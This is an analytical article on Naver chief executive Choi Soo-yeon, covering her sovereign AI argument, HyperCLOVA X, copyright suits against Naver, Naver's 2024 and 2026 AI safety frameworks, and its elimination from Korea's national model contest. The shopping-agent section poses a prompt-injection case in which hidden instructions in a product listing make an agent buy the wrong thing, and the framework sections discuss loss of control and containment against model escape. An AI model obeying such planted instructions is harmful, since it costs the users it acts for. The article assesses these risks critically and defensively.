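# Choi Soo-yeon, Naver's chief executive, on sovereign AI and AI safety

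## Who Choi Soo-yeon is and why she argues for sovereign AI

Choi Soo-yeon has been chief executive of Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, since March 2022. Naver runs the country's leading search engine along with shopping, payment, map, comics and cloud businesses. Choi has made "sovereign AI" the company's main public argument for building its own models. This is the view that a country should have artificial intelligence that it can build, run and change under its own control. Under Choi, Naver has also signed an international pledge on severe AI risks and published two editions of a safety framework.

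Choi studied engineering at Seoul National University and worked in communications and marketing at Naver in the 2000s. She then retrained as a lawyer, practised in mergers and acquisitions and took a degree at Harvard Law School. In 2019 she returned to Naver as head of global business support (Gordon, 2024, *The CEO leading 'Korea's Google' in its battle against Big Tech*). Her promotion to chief executive three years later owed much to a scandal. In May 2021 a senior Naver developer died by suicide after complaining of a toxic work culture. A union inquiry found that executives had bullied him for years, and in a later government survey more than half of employees said they had felt bullied at least once in six months. The chief executive, Han Seong-sook, stepped down, and the board chose Choi to repair the culture.

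Choi became Naver's chief executive in March 2022, when the government was scrutinising the company's market dominance, according to Fortune's short profile *Choi Soo-yeon*. Her first contract ran to 2025, and she is now in her second term. In a later version of the profile, Fortune calls sovereign AI Naver's next big idea.

### Models, weights and control

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and adapts to many uses, from answering search queries to summarising contracts. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own machines, retrain it on private documents and keep using it if a supplier turns hostile. A customer who uses a model only through a company's remote service has much less control, because the company can change the price or the model's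 behaviour, or shut the service off.

People at Naver define sovereign AI in different ways. Naver Cloud, the subsidiary that develops the company's models and sells cloud services, gave a strict definition in *HyperCLOVA X*, a text on the European Commission's Futurium site. It defined sovereign AI as infrastructure and a model that let a country or company fully own and control its data.

In October 2026, Bae Seong-jun, a Naver Cloud executive, defined sovereignty more loosely, as the ability to build, run and change the whole stack by domestic decision (최, 2026, *"컴퓨팅 주권은 소유 아닌 의사결정권"⋯네이버클라우드, 'AI 운영 주권' 개념 제시*). He divided the stack into chips and power, data centres, cloud, and models and services, and said that practically no country can supply every layer from its own technology and capital. By his definition, a service can run on foreign chips and even a foreign model and still count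 as sovereign, as long as people in Korea decide where the data are stored, which security rules apply and who may change the service.

The difference between these definitions has commercial consequences. The strict one makes the model Naver built itself essential, while under Bae's the model is replaceable and the essential part is experience in running a domestic cloud, which Naver Cloud sells.

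### HyperCLOVA X

Naver completed its language model HyperCLOVA in 2021. In NAVER's *Letter to shareholders* (2023), Choi described it as one of a handful of language models with more than 100 billion parameters, and the first of them trained mainly in Korean. She said Naver had spent about 1 trillion won on AI over the previous three to four years. Naver released the model's successor, HyperCLOVA X, in August 2023, along with the AI search service Cue: and the chatbot CLOVA X.

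Naver's most repeated claim about these models is about the amount of training data, but versions of it differ. Gordon reports Naver's claim that it trained the earlier HyperCLOVA on 6,500 times as much Korean data as OpenAI used for GPT-3. In the second part of Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X*, Naver Cloud applies the same figure to all of HyperCLOVA X's training data. That cannot be right, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly 300 billion tokens (word fragments), and 6,500 times that would be about two quadrillion, far more text than any developer is known to have gathered. The claim about Korean data is believable, but it is less impressive than it sounds because GPT-3's training data held very little Korean.

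Gordon wrote in April 2024 that recent studies had found that HyperCLOVA X outperformed OpenAI's GPT in Korean. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report*, published that month, describes a family of models trained on a mix of Korean, English and code. Naver's researchers reported strong reasoning in Korean, competitive results in English, mathematics and programming, and some ability to translate between languages they had not targeted. These results are Naver's own, measured against the models of early 2024, and are now out of date.

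Naver Cloud has since expanded the family with a reasoning model in mid-2025, then a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and a smaller "omni" model in January 2026, and it gives away the weights of a line called SEED. *네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다* (현, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it was developing a 500-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA X for the second half of the year, to compete with Chinese models on performance per token. The article also gives that day's usage ranking from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. Six of the top ten were Chinese, three were versions of Anthropic's Claude, and none was Korean. OpenRouter's customers are developers around the world, so the ranking is weak evidence of what suits a Korean pensioner, but it does show how far Naver is from winning over the global market it was aiming at.

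By autumn the strategy had broadened. *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?* (이, 2026) describes Naver upgrading HyperCLOVA X, building AI for particular industries and researching "world models", which represent physical surroundings. In September the government picked Naver Cloud to build a cybersecurity model from HyperCLOVA X and EXAONE, the model family of the rival Korean group LG, according to *네이버클라우드, 정부 보안 특화 AI 사업자 선정…공격·방어 '투트랙' 개발* (김, 2026). HyperCLOVA X itself now draws on foreign work, as Naver Cloud combines training techniques and datasets from Nvidia's open Nemotron models with its own Korean data, according to *엔비디아 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"…네모트론 협력 확대* (권, 2026).

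### The argument as Choi has made it

Choi's early argument for AI was about competition, not sovereignty. Her shareholder letter of August 2023 is about how Naver beats richer rivals, and it never uses the phrase "sovereign AI". She presents AI as a fourth great wave after search, mobile and e-commerce, each of which had seemed to threaten Naver's existence. She wrote that Naver would get through this one because it had data that no competitor had: Korea's largest share of search queries, reviews of 2.4 million shops and restaurants, 1.5 billion product listings, and more than 100 million payments a month. Three days later, in a keynote that NAVER (2023) published, she named search technology, infrastructure and data as the company's advantages, again without using the phrase "sovereign AI".

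By April 2024 Choi was using the term "sovereign AI", but in an odd sense. Gordon reports that she used it for a model tailored to an individual user, and quotes her saying that each group will need a model that best understands it. She hardly referred to countries. In the same interview she made a political point that she has continued to make. She said the world was heading towards one or two search companies and one or two commerce companies, and that Naver was fighting to preserve diversity.

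Choi made her fullest statement of the argument that July, at a business forum on the island of Jeju. In NAVER's *CEO Choi Soo-yeon takes part in panel discussion*, she contrasts a model that understands local language, culture and context with a "foreigner-like" one that merely speaks many languages well. She argued that a search engine shows users several documents and lets them choose, while an AI system will mostly give them one answer. Because "there is no one single answer to anything in the world", she said, the world needs many models, rooted in different regions' histories. She acknowledged that sovereign AI came out of Naver's hard thinking about how to compete with the global technology giants. Asia Business Daily's *Choi Su-yeon, Naver CEO, "Collaborating with Various Companies"* reports that she also claimed at the forum that Korea was practically the only country in Asia, apart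 from China, to have built a very large generative model around its own language "from scratch", and said Naver would help other countries do the same.

Choi shifted her emphasis again in Tokyo in April 2026. Naver's AI "is not just about building larger and more advanced models", she said in a speech quoted in NAVER LABS's *Shaping the Infrastructure of Future Cities* (2026). The aim was to bring services to users, help small businesses grow, and help each country keep its "digital sovereignty". She said AI had become social infrastructure, and gave the example of CareCall, which telephones elderly people living alone to check on them. Asia Business Daily's *Suyeon Choi* (2026) reports that she promised to respect each country's culture and values through sovereign AI, though Naver was itself a foreign supplier to her Japanese audience. At a German business conference in Seoul on 31 October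 2026, she relied little on the concept of sovereign AI. She said the real tipping point for AI in industry would come when small firms could use it easily, according to 박 (2026), in *네이버 최수연 "中企까지 AI 활용할 때 산업 티핑포인트 올 것"*.

So a case about Naver's competitive moat became a case about cultural diversity, and then one about national capacity and public services. Pulled out of the speeches, the premises are roughly these:

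1. A model takes on the language and culture of its training data, so people need models grounded in their own.
2. Countries and institutions should control what happens to their data.
3. It is dangerous for a few foreign firms to supply everyone's answers.
4. A local company can hold out against those firms, because Naver did so against Google.

Choi herself bases her case for sovereign AI on culture, concentration and Naver's record. The detailed argument about controlling data comes mainly from her colleagues at Naver Cloud.

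### Does a Korean model serve Koreans better?

Naver Cloud's evidence on Futurium is partly about price. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. A tokeniser designed around English may use one token for a whole English word but break Korean into many small pieces. Naver Cloud cites an experiment in which processing Korean with GPT-4 cost 347% more than processing English. The extra cost was a real burden, but it came from an engineering choice that any foreign developer can reverse by building a tokeniser with more Korean in it.

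The cultural evidence is similarly mixed. Naver Cloud notes that 89% of the training data for Meta's Llama 2 was in English. It also cites a famous Korean joke. Someone asked ChatGPT about the time the fifteenth-century King Sejong threw a MacBook, and ChatGPT supplied the details. Naver Cloud blames a poor grasp of Korean history, but the more likely problem is that ChatGPT accepts false premises in questions, which a model can do even if it can correctly identify Sejong. Naver's work on prejudice supports the cultural argument better. Its researchers built KoSBi, a dataset of social biases specific to Korea, and found that filtering with it cut unsafe output by 16.47%. Building the dataset required knowledge of Korean society, but foreign developers can now learn from the research too.

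Choi's case is hardest to reconcile with comments by Naver's own finance chief, Kim Nam-sun. In a May 2023 interview that Naver posted on its site, he said that advances in AI would narrow the gap between languages "very, very quickly". He thought language had protected Naver less than its position as the starting point for Korean internet traffic and its ownership of the data that came with it.

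If Kim was right, fluency in Korean will become less of an advantage over time. Local knowledge, such as which clinic is open or what people in Busan think of a restaurant, will remain an advantage for longer. But Naver can supply that information to a model when a user asks a question, even if another company trained the model. The case for Naver's services is therefore much stronger than the case for training a Korean foundation model from scratch, and Choi's recent speeches have shifted towards services. Asia Business Daily's *CEO Choi Su-yeon at the General Meeting* reported that at the March 2025 shareholders' meeting she was already calling the company's direction "On-Service AI", meaning AI built into products people use. A blind test in which Koreans compared today's HyperCLOVA X with today's foreign models on questions about Korean life would be much more informative than a benchmark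 lead from 2024.

Choi's point about the single answer still holds, because it concerns power more than skill. But it does not imply that each country should have one model. A Korean who asks HyperCLOVA X still gets a single answer, from a company that held 59% of the Korean search market in September 2023, by Gordon's figures. The kind of diversity Choi praised in Jeju would need several models, including foreign ones, competing inside Korea.

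### Naver's record against Google

Choi told Gordon that Naver was perhaps the only company in the world to have survived competition with both Google and Amazon. This is a real achievement, and she explains it well in her 2023 letter. Naver understood Korean queries and streets better than its rivals did. In 2000 it began sorting results by type (news, blogs, images), several years before Google did something similar. Because there was little Korean writing on the web, Naver got its users to produce more, through a question-and-answer service in 2002 and blogs and message boards in 2003.

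Naver still leads Korean search, but it has been losing ground to Google for years. Fortune puts its share at 79% in 2016 and 62.2% in 2022, and Gordon's later figure is lower still. These figures may not all come from the same tracker, but the decline is clear enough. Much of Naver's strength came from hosting content that competitors could not match, which makes its success a much better precedent for a company with exclusive data and a captive audience than for a country that wants to train a competitive model.

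### Who gets the protection?

The argument from control is strongest where data must stay inside an organization. In a March 2025 speech published by NAVER, Kim Yu-won, who runs Naver Cloud, gave two examples: a model for the state nuclear operator, built on more than forty years of internal records, and a financial service for the Bank of Korea. 최 (2026) reported in *왜 네이버가 국방에?* that Naver Cloud proposes to train a model for the armed forces partway on public and unclassified material, then finish training it on secret data inside the military network. In *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것"* (장, 2026), a Naver interviewee argued that Korea must have a model it can use in a national crisis without relying on foreign ones. Naver was committing 4,000 of its own graphics processors, worth about 200 billion won, to the security project.

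These are serious uses, and a remote American service would suit them badly. But a foreign model with downloadable weights, installed in the same closed network, would keep the data just as private, and Bae himself said that such models are widening Korea's options. A domestic developer adds assurance about how the model was made, and someone within reach of Korean law to maintain it. That is worth paying for in a nuclear plant. It is worth much less to an ordinary person using a chatbot, because privacy and consumer law protect them, and using a Korean model does not strengthen either.

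A blunter objection is that patriotic language hides the question of who owns the Korean text behind a Korean model and who gets paid for it. Naver Cloud says on Futurium that the blog posts, forum threads and answers in its training data built up "with user consent" over more than twenty years. But someone who started a Naver blog in 2003 could not have had a generative model in mind. Letting a company host and display your writing is different from letting it train a commercial AI system on it, even if the terms can be read to cover both.

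In January 2025 South Korea's three main terrestrial broadcasters, KBS, MBC and SBS, sued Naver for allegedly training AI on their news content without permission. Naver says it acted within its existing content agreements, according to the OECD's *Korean Broadcasters Sue Naver Over Alleged Unauthorized AI Training on News Content*. In April 2025 the Korean newspaper association complained to the Fair Trade Commission that Naver had used articles without permission to train HyperCLOVA and HyperCLOVA X, and that its AI search answers distorted or left out sources. Naver replied that it does not use news without consent, according to coverage collected in the OECD's *Naver Faces Investigation for Unauthorized AI News Data Usage*.

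Argument in the broadcasters' case against Naver ended on 1 December 2026, and the Seoul Central District Court will rule on 4 February 2027, according to 이 (2026), in *지상파 3사·네이버 'AI 무단학습' 소송 내년 2월 선고*. The ruling will be the first Korean judgment on whether an AI company may train on a news organisation's work. The court has to decide what Naver's terms cover, whether news reports count as copyright works, and whether Naver broke unfair competition law. The broadcasters estimate their loss at 41.0 to 47.7 billion won, based on the cost of producing news and a 2025 academic method for pricing its use in AI.

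That is about a twentieth of what Choi said Naver had spent on AI by August 2023, so the company could afford to lose, though other publishers would surely follow. A win based on Naver's existing agreements might matter more, because it would confirm that Naver may train on material that a foreign developer or a Korean start-up would have to negotiate for. Choi was probably right when she told shareholders in 2023 that this kind of data was Naver's advantage over everyone else.

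## The Seoul safety commitments and Naver's two safety frameworks

An AI model can be dangerous even if the country using it owns and runs it. Naver publicly addressed that risk on 21 May 2024, when it and fifteen other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit. Samsung Electronics was the only other Korean company among the original signatories.

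The commitments centre on thresholds, the levels of risk that a company would treat as intolerable unless it could reduce them. The full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Each signatory promised to set thresholds, explain how it chose them, give specific examples of what would cross them, and describe its safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below the thresholds.

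Signatories also agreed to assign people and resources to this work, to be open with governments and the public about it, and to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A company that later changed its approach would say so publicly and explain why.

The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which the signatories defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. HyperCLOVA X hardly fits that definition today, and its fit was doubtful in 2024. But Naver called it a frontier AI model in an August 2024 blog post on its approach to AI safety (NAVER, 2024), so it would be awkward for the company to say now that the commitments never covered its models.

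Naver published its first framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the summit and almost eight months before the deadline. Six other signatories, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, had still not published one when the research nonprofit METR compiled its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

### What Choi has said about safety

Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, represented the company at the leaders' session in Seoul. According to Naver, he argued that AI safety depends on having many models that respect different cultures. He also made the point about single answers that Choi repeated on Jeju two months later, and added that children are especially exposed and that a few dominant systems would shape how people understand their own history.

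This is a reasonable worry about cultural influence, but it has little to do with the severe risks the commitments address. More models could even increase those risks, because each capable new model is another tool people can misuse, and another developer has to get the safeguards right.

Choi's own statements on safety are brief. Just before the summit, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked her how Naver approached safety. According to NAVER, Choi cited the ethics principles the company adopted in 2021 and its "red team", which attacks Naver's own models to find faults. At a conference in Daejeon in early June, she said that AI "stirs up several concerns" and offered Naver's safety framework as a guide for other countries, as Jie (2024) reported in *[Innovate Korea] Naver CEO affirms commitment to develop safe, sovereign AI*. Naver had not yet published the framework.

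Choi's fullest statement came in the press release of 17 June, in which NAVER quotes her as saying HyperCLOVA X had proved that cultural and geopolitical context affects a model's safety as well as its performance. She has a point, as Naver's KoSBi dataset showed, and developers who do their safety training mostly in English can leave gaps in other languages. But a recipe for a nerve agent is equally dangerous in any language, and her remark does not cover that kind of risk.

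Choi spoke about diversity in the digital economy on 11 February 2025 at the Paris summit, which was the deadline for the safety frameworks. According to Naver, she and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet were the only business executives on the panel. Naver's summary of her talk covers search, shopping recommendations and tools for webtoon artists, but not the framework or any severe risk. Naver's 2024 press release names "severe disempowerment of the human species" as a danger to guard against, but Choi's quoted remarks do not include the phrase. She has said very little publicly about catastrophic risk, so the evidence for Naver's position has to come from the documents the company published under her.

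### The 2024 framework

Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) covers two risks. One is loss of control, which Naver defines as AI systems severely disempowering humanity. The other is misuse, such as using an AI system to develop biochemical weapons.

To address the risk of loss of control, Naver said it would assess frontier systems every three months, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold. Because bigger models usually perform better, Naver said the amount of computing used in training could indicate capability.

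Suppose, with invented numbers, that Naver reviews a model on 1 January that took 100 units of computing to train, and the next review is due on 1 April. If Naver finishes a successor in February, the review can wait until April if the new model took 400 units to train, but Naver has to review it immediately if it took 600.

The trigger is crude because a successor that used only 150 units of computing but much better training methods could be far more capable without setting it off. Measuring performance directly also has a problem, because a model that scores 20 out of 100 on a test can never improve sixfold on it. Still, the trigger would catch some large jumps. The 500-billion-parameter model that Naver was developing in June 2026 is almost sixteen times the size of the 32-billion-parameter model it released that January. Computing does not always rise in proportion to size, but an increase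 that large would be a good reason not to wait for the next quarterly date.

A bigger weakness is that Naver never wrote down what the reviewers should look for or what finding would stop a model. The framework commits the company to watching for "signs of alarm" but doesn't describe any. The loss-of-control half therefore schedules reviews without setting a threshold, although thresholds were the core of the Seoul promise.

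For misuse, Naver drew up a grid that classifies systems by whether their purpose is general or special and by how much they need safety guardrails.

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until Naver has added safeguards |
| Special purpose | Open to authorised users only | Do not deploy |

The "do not deploy" cell is the firmest commitment in either of Naver's frameworks, but Naver weakened it from the start. In the accompanying text, Naver wrote only that such cases may exist "in theory". In a press release the same day, it said it would hold back any system that needs extensive safeguards, whatever its purpose, until it had reduced the risks enough, which turns the ban into a delay. Naver also gave no test for telling a high need for safeguards from a low one.

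Naver planned to review risks in three stages. Staff from different teams would discuss them at the Future AI Center, a working group on risk management would choose which issues to raise, and the board or its risk management committee would make the final decision. Naver had created the center in January 2024 as a unit reporting directly to Choi, with Ha Jung-woo leading a team of about 100, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*.

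### ASF 2.0

Naver published its second framework on 7 July 2026 and now calls the first one "ASF Beta". NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, Naver is building AI into many services, and the same model can be riskier in one service than in another. Second, a single service may now combine several models, some from other companies, so checking each model alone can miss problems caused by combining them. Third, South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026.

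These are good reasons to examine services. Naver would have learned little from the old approach about a product that runs partly on someone else's model.

ASF 2.0 starts with three groups to protect: users, other members of society, and the "AI service ecosystem". Naver does not define the last group, but it presumably includes the sellers and creators who depend on its platforms. For each group, Naver aims to protect life and physical safety, protect economic value and prevent unjust discrimination. It lists the nine combinations in a table without giving an example of a risk in any of them.

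Naver then uses a new grid to set the level of precaution. A "special domain" service is one that uses AI classed as high-impact under the AI Basic Act. If such a service could have a high impact on the people and values on Naver's list, the company assesses that impact before launch and keeps evaluating the service afterwards. If the likely impact is low, Naver prepares safeguards suited to the service in advance, as it does for general services with a broad range of uses. For a general service with narrow scope and low impact, it sets basic safeguards and deals with problems after launch.

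The 2024 and 2026 grids look alike, but the outcome in the most serious cell changed from "do not deploy" to an impact assessment and continued testing.

Naver applies all this through a consultation process called CHEC 2.0. The original CHEC, from 2022, let teams discuss the ethics of a planned service. The new version adds safety and runs from planning until after launch. Lee (2026) reports in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* that Naver had already used the new process on AI Tab, which it unveiled in June 2026.

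The framework has three layers of oversight. The teams that build and run services carry it out. Above them are the risk management working group and the AI Safety Center, which Naver set up in March 2026 under its chief corporate responsibility officer. The board has the final say through its risk management committee. A permanent safety office is an improvement on a discussion forum. Naver says the center stays independent while supporting the product teams, but it does not say whether the center can block a launch.

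### A shopping agent under both frameworks

Naver's AI Shopping Agent helps people choose products. Imagine a later version that can also place orders and pay for them.

The 2024 framework would apply to the shopping agent, even though Naver now describes that framework as covering models. The Korean edition of NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) defines "AI systems" to include both models and services. If the agent ran on a frontier model, Naver would have to review that model for loss-of-control risk every three months. Shopping is a general purpose on the misuse grid, so the result would depend on the need for guardrails. If testers found that a dishonest seller could hide instructions in a product listing and make the agent buy the wrong thing, the need would be high, and Naver would have to withhold the agent until it had fixed the problem.

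Under ASF 2.0, Naver would consider ordinary harms much more carefully. The agent could cost users money, recommend a dangerous heater, or steer customers away from small shops that rely on Naver for income. All of these harms fit the nine combinations, while the 2024 framework does not specifically address most of them. Shopping is probably outside the special domain, but the agent would have a broad range of uses, so Naver would have to prepare safeguards before launch. Naver would also run a safety evaluation to decide whether the agent met its standards, though ASF 2.0 does not specify what happens if the agent fails.

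For a shopping agent, I would expect the newer process to catch more of the problems that customers actually meet.

The older framework is better suited to handling a model that should not be released at all. This difference matters more as Naver takes on higher-stakes work. For example, Naver Cloud has agreed to develop military command systems with Korea University, according to the OECD's *Naver Cloud and Korea University Partner to Develop Military AI Systems* (2026).

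### What Naver left out

Naver writes that it built ASF 2.0 on the misuse risks in the first framework, but it does not say what happened to the other half of that framework.

| | 2024 framework | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | One of two named risks | No such category |
| Timing of reviews | Every three months, or at a sixfold rise in performance | Before and after launch, with no fixed interval |
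| Most serious outcome | Do not deploy | Impact assessment before launch, then continued evaluation |
| Dedicated safety office | Future AI Center | AI Safety Center |
| Final decision | Board or its risk committee | Board, through its risk committee |

The timing is odd, because Naver named loss of control as a risk when its main AI products answered questions, then dropped the category as it began to offer agents that act for people. Naver does acknowledge in ASF 2.0 that agents "autonomously reason and act" within limits set by users, and it promises to examine risks that need new definitions, but it had already defined loss of control.

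It is unclear whether the 2024 rules still apply. Naver keeps the old framework on its website, and the current copy lists the AI Safety Center as the document's manager. That office was created in March 2026, so Naver has reissued the document since then, which suggests that it is still maintained. But when a company labels a document "Beta" and then publishes version 2.0, it usually intends to replace the earlier one. ASF 2.0 neither explicitly keeps nor repeals the quarterly reviews, but it seems more likely that it replaces the 2024 rules.

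If Naver did drop them, it owed the public an explanation under the Seoul commitments. Its three reasons explain why it added checks on services, but not why it would stop checking its most capable models for loss of control, especially while training larger ones. Naver could reasonably argue that HyperCLOVA X is too far behind the leading models to pose such a risk, but it has not made that argument in ASF 2.0.

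The three-month rule called for about eight reviews between June 2024 and July 2026, but Naver does not appear to have published the results of any. It did publish a technical report in April 2024, two months before the framework existed, in which HyperCLOVA X had the best harmlessness score among the models compared, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*. The August 2024 blog post describes regular red-team tests in 14 areas but gives no results. The areas it names include hate speech, factual errors and copyright, but none concerns weapons or loss of control.

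### How outside assessors rated the 2024 framework

Two organisations have compared Naver's first framework with those of other developers. Neither assessment covers ASF 2.0.

The December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the nonprofit METR, checked twelve companies' policies for nine elements. It found five in Naver's: safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment, a schedule for evaluations, accountability, and a plan for updates. It did not find capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting development, or a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Tests that don't draw out those abilities can make a dangerous model look harmless.

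Naver had promised in Seoul to set thresholds, secure its model weights and be ready to halt development. Of the twelve companies, only Naver had a policy that didn't cover weight security. Naver presumably protects its weights in practice, but the omission is strange for a company that sells sovereign AI, because control over a model means much less if someone else can steal it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies for the organisation SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Naver scored 10% overall and came eleventh, ahead of only the Canadian developer Cohere. The median was 18%, and the highest score was Anthropic's 34%. Naver scored 7% for identifying risks, 7% for analysing them, 8% for treating them and 18% for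 governance.

Naver scored 90% for specifying how often it would evaluate its models, second only to Anthropic, and 90% for board oversight, tied with OpenAI for the highest score. But it scored zero for internal audit and for containment, meaning the security measures that stop a model from being stolen or escaping.

Stelling and colleagues caution that they scored written commitments, and that a company may do more or less in practice than its framework promises. They also checked whether a commitment was present, without judging how well it would work. For example, Naver scored 90% for evaluation frequency because it set a precise schedule, even though it never said what would count as a bad result.

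ASF 2.0 also omits that schedule. If SaferAI scored the new text by the same method, Naver would probably keep its marks for board oversight and might gain some for the AI Safety Center. But it would lose most of its marks for evaluation frequency, one of the two areas where it had been among the best.

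## The national AI model contest and Choi's views on Korean policy

Naver wrote its own safety rules, which outsiders could only evaluate, but the Ministry of Science and ICT set the rules for South Korea's national AI model contest. In January 2026, the ministry eliminated Naver for failing a rule on sovereignty, which Choi had made the centre of her public case for the company.

The government launched the contest in June 2025 to produce a Korean foundation model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. In August it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage, and NC AI, which belongs to the games company NCSoft. The state supplied graphics processors and data, and expected the teams to release their results as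 open source. It planned to judge their work about every six months and drop teams at each stage. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert review for 35 and user ratings for 25.

### The borrowed encoder

A language model needs a separate component, called an encoder, to turn a photograph into numbers it can process alongside words. The encoder has its own weights, which are trained on huge numbers of captioned images. To save that work, a developer can attach another company's trained encoder to its own language model and train the two to work together. If the developer "freezes" the encoder, its weights stay exactly as the other company left them while the rest of the system is trained.

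In early January 2026, an analysis that circulated among developers compared the encoder in Naver's 32-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA X model with one from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The two sets of weights had a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98%, according to Lee's *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*. Cosine similarity measures how closely two sets of weights point in the same direction, and encoders trained separately from random starting points would normally score close to zero.

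Such figures can mislead, as they did a few days earlier when someone accused Upstage of copying a model from China's Zhipu AI because some of the two models' internal scaling values were similar. Those values usually start at one and stay positive, so they look alike whoever did the training. Upstage showed its training logs at a public session on 2 January, and the accuser apologised. The evidence against Naver, which admitted using Qwen, was much stronger because Pearson correlation subtracts the average from each set of values before comparing them, which removes this false resemblance.

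It is less clear whether Naver had changed the encoder at all. Lee describes it as fine-tuned, while the ministry said Naver had written in its technical report that it used the weights unchanged. An exact copy would score 100%, so either Naver made small adjustments or the analysis used a slightly different Qwen release. Either way, almost everything the encoder had learned came from Alibaba.

Naver replied that it had built the model's "brain", the part that handles language and reasoning, entirely in-house. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve and called the use of Qwen a strategic choice for compatibility and efficiency. It also said that it had its own image technology and that big global companies routinely reuse standard encoders.

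### Elimination on 15 January

Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, announced the first-stage results on 15 January. LG AI Research scored highest in all three categories, and SK Telecom and Upstage also advanced. The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for failing the independence requirement, and dropped NC AI too, according to Bizhankook's *'White Apron' Naver Eliminated*.

The ministry did not publish the full scores, but NC AI probably had the lowest. The ministry had planned to cut only one team, and if Naver had come last, it could have kept to that plan by dropping Naver alone. Naver would therefore probably have survived without the independence rule.

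In a briefing transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project*, Ryu explained that the rule required a team to reset its model's weights and train them itself. He accepted that developers commonly use outside encoders, but objected that Naver had left the weights of its video and audio encoders frozen, which he saw as free-riding on someone else's training.

Naver had not asked the ministry about the encoders in advance. After the controversy broke, Naver said that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small, but the ministry had already finished its evaluation and did not take this into account. Naver was probably right about the size. The vision encoder it later built has 637 million parameters. An encoder that size would be about 2% of a 32-billion-parameter model, though the model could not process images without it.

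Naver also had some reason to complain about the rule. The government had asked for models designed and trained from scratch, but Lee reports that its detailed guidelines focused on the main model and left room for argument about encoders. After the elimination, Ryu promised more specific standards, including scores based on how much of the training a team did itself. Setting those standards before the contest would have been fairer. Still, Naver could have asked for clarification, and a company that sells sovereign AI should have expected trouble over a Chinese component.

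The ministry opened a call for one more team and let the eliminated companies apply. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao, Korea's other big internet company, said they were not considering applying, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). People in the industry said a newcomer would have to catch up with three established teams and would tie up staff it needed elsewhere.

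### Choi's answer

Choi said on Naver's results call in February 2026 that the company would "fully respect and humbly accept" the government's judgment, but "we do not believe the result reflects our technological competitiveness", according to The Investor. She expected little effect on Naver's sovereign AI strategy or its revenue from business customers.

Choi's revenue forecast was reasonable. Enterprise services brought in 587.8 billion won in 2025, less than 5% of Naver's total revenue of 12.04 trillion won. That business grew mainly through projects abroad and renting out processors.

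She was also largely right about the technology, because the ministry objected to how Naver had obtained a component, not to how well the model worked. But her quoted remarks do not address the ministry's finding that the model was not independent enough. Her 2024 claim in Jeju that Korea had built a very large language model "from scratch" can stand, because the ministry did not object to the language part of HyperCLOVA X. However, Naver could not claim to have built from scratch the whole system it entered in a contest for sovereign models.

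### Training from scratch or control

The main argument for requiring teams to train from scratch is that it builds skill. People who have trained a model know how to fix it, retrain it and build the next one, and a country that only assembles foreign parts may never have such people. Training from scratch also lets a developer account for the data behind a model, which matters to an army or a nuclear operator because neither can easily inspect billions of weights for hidden faults.

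The argument about being cut off is weaker. An expert quoted by Lee warned that Naver's model could become hard to maintain if Alibaba withdrew Qwen's licence. That depends on the licence's terms, and many open licences are irrevocable for copies that a developer has already released. Alibaba could withhold future versions, but it could not delete copies already held in Korean data centres. Korea depends much more heavily on Nvidia, whose processors the government supplies to the contestants.

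Ryu's distinction between frozen and updated weights is also hard to defend. If Naver had let Qwen's weights change slightly during training, it would have met his specific objection while keeping nearly everything the encoder had learned at Alibaba.

최 reports that in October 2026 Bae Seong-jun of Naver Cloud gave an opposite, looser definition, under which sovereignty depends on the right to make decisions rather than on ownership. Naver's January entry would easily meet that standard, and so would a service built entirely on Qwen if a Korean company ran it.

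Bae's definition also supports his pitch for the government to buy more from Korean cloud companies. He said foreign companies had 62.1% of Korea's market for rented computing infrastructure in 2021, and that the public sector was almost the only source of steady demand that could help Korean cloud companies maintain their skills. He wanted agencies to take out multi-year cloud subscriptions instead of buying their own equipment. But the interior ministry's budget for moving public systems to the cloud had fallen from 178.6 billion won in 2022 to 65.2 billion in 2026, and 42.4% of systems have been moved so far.

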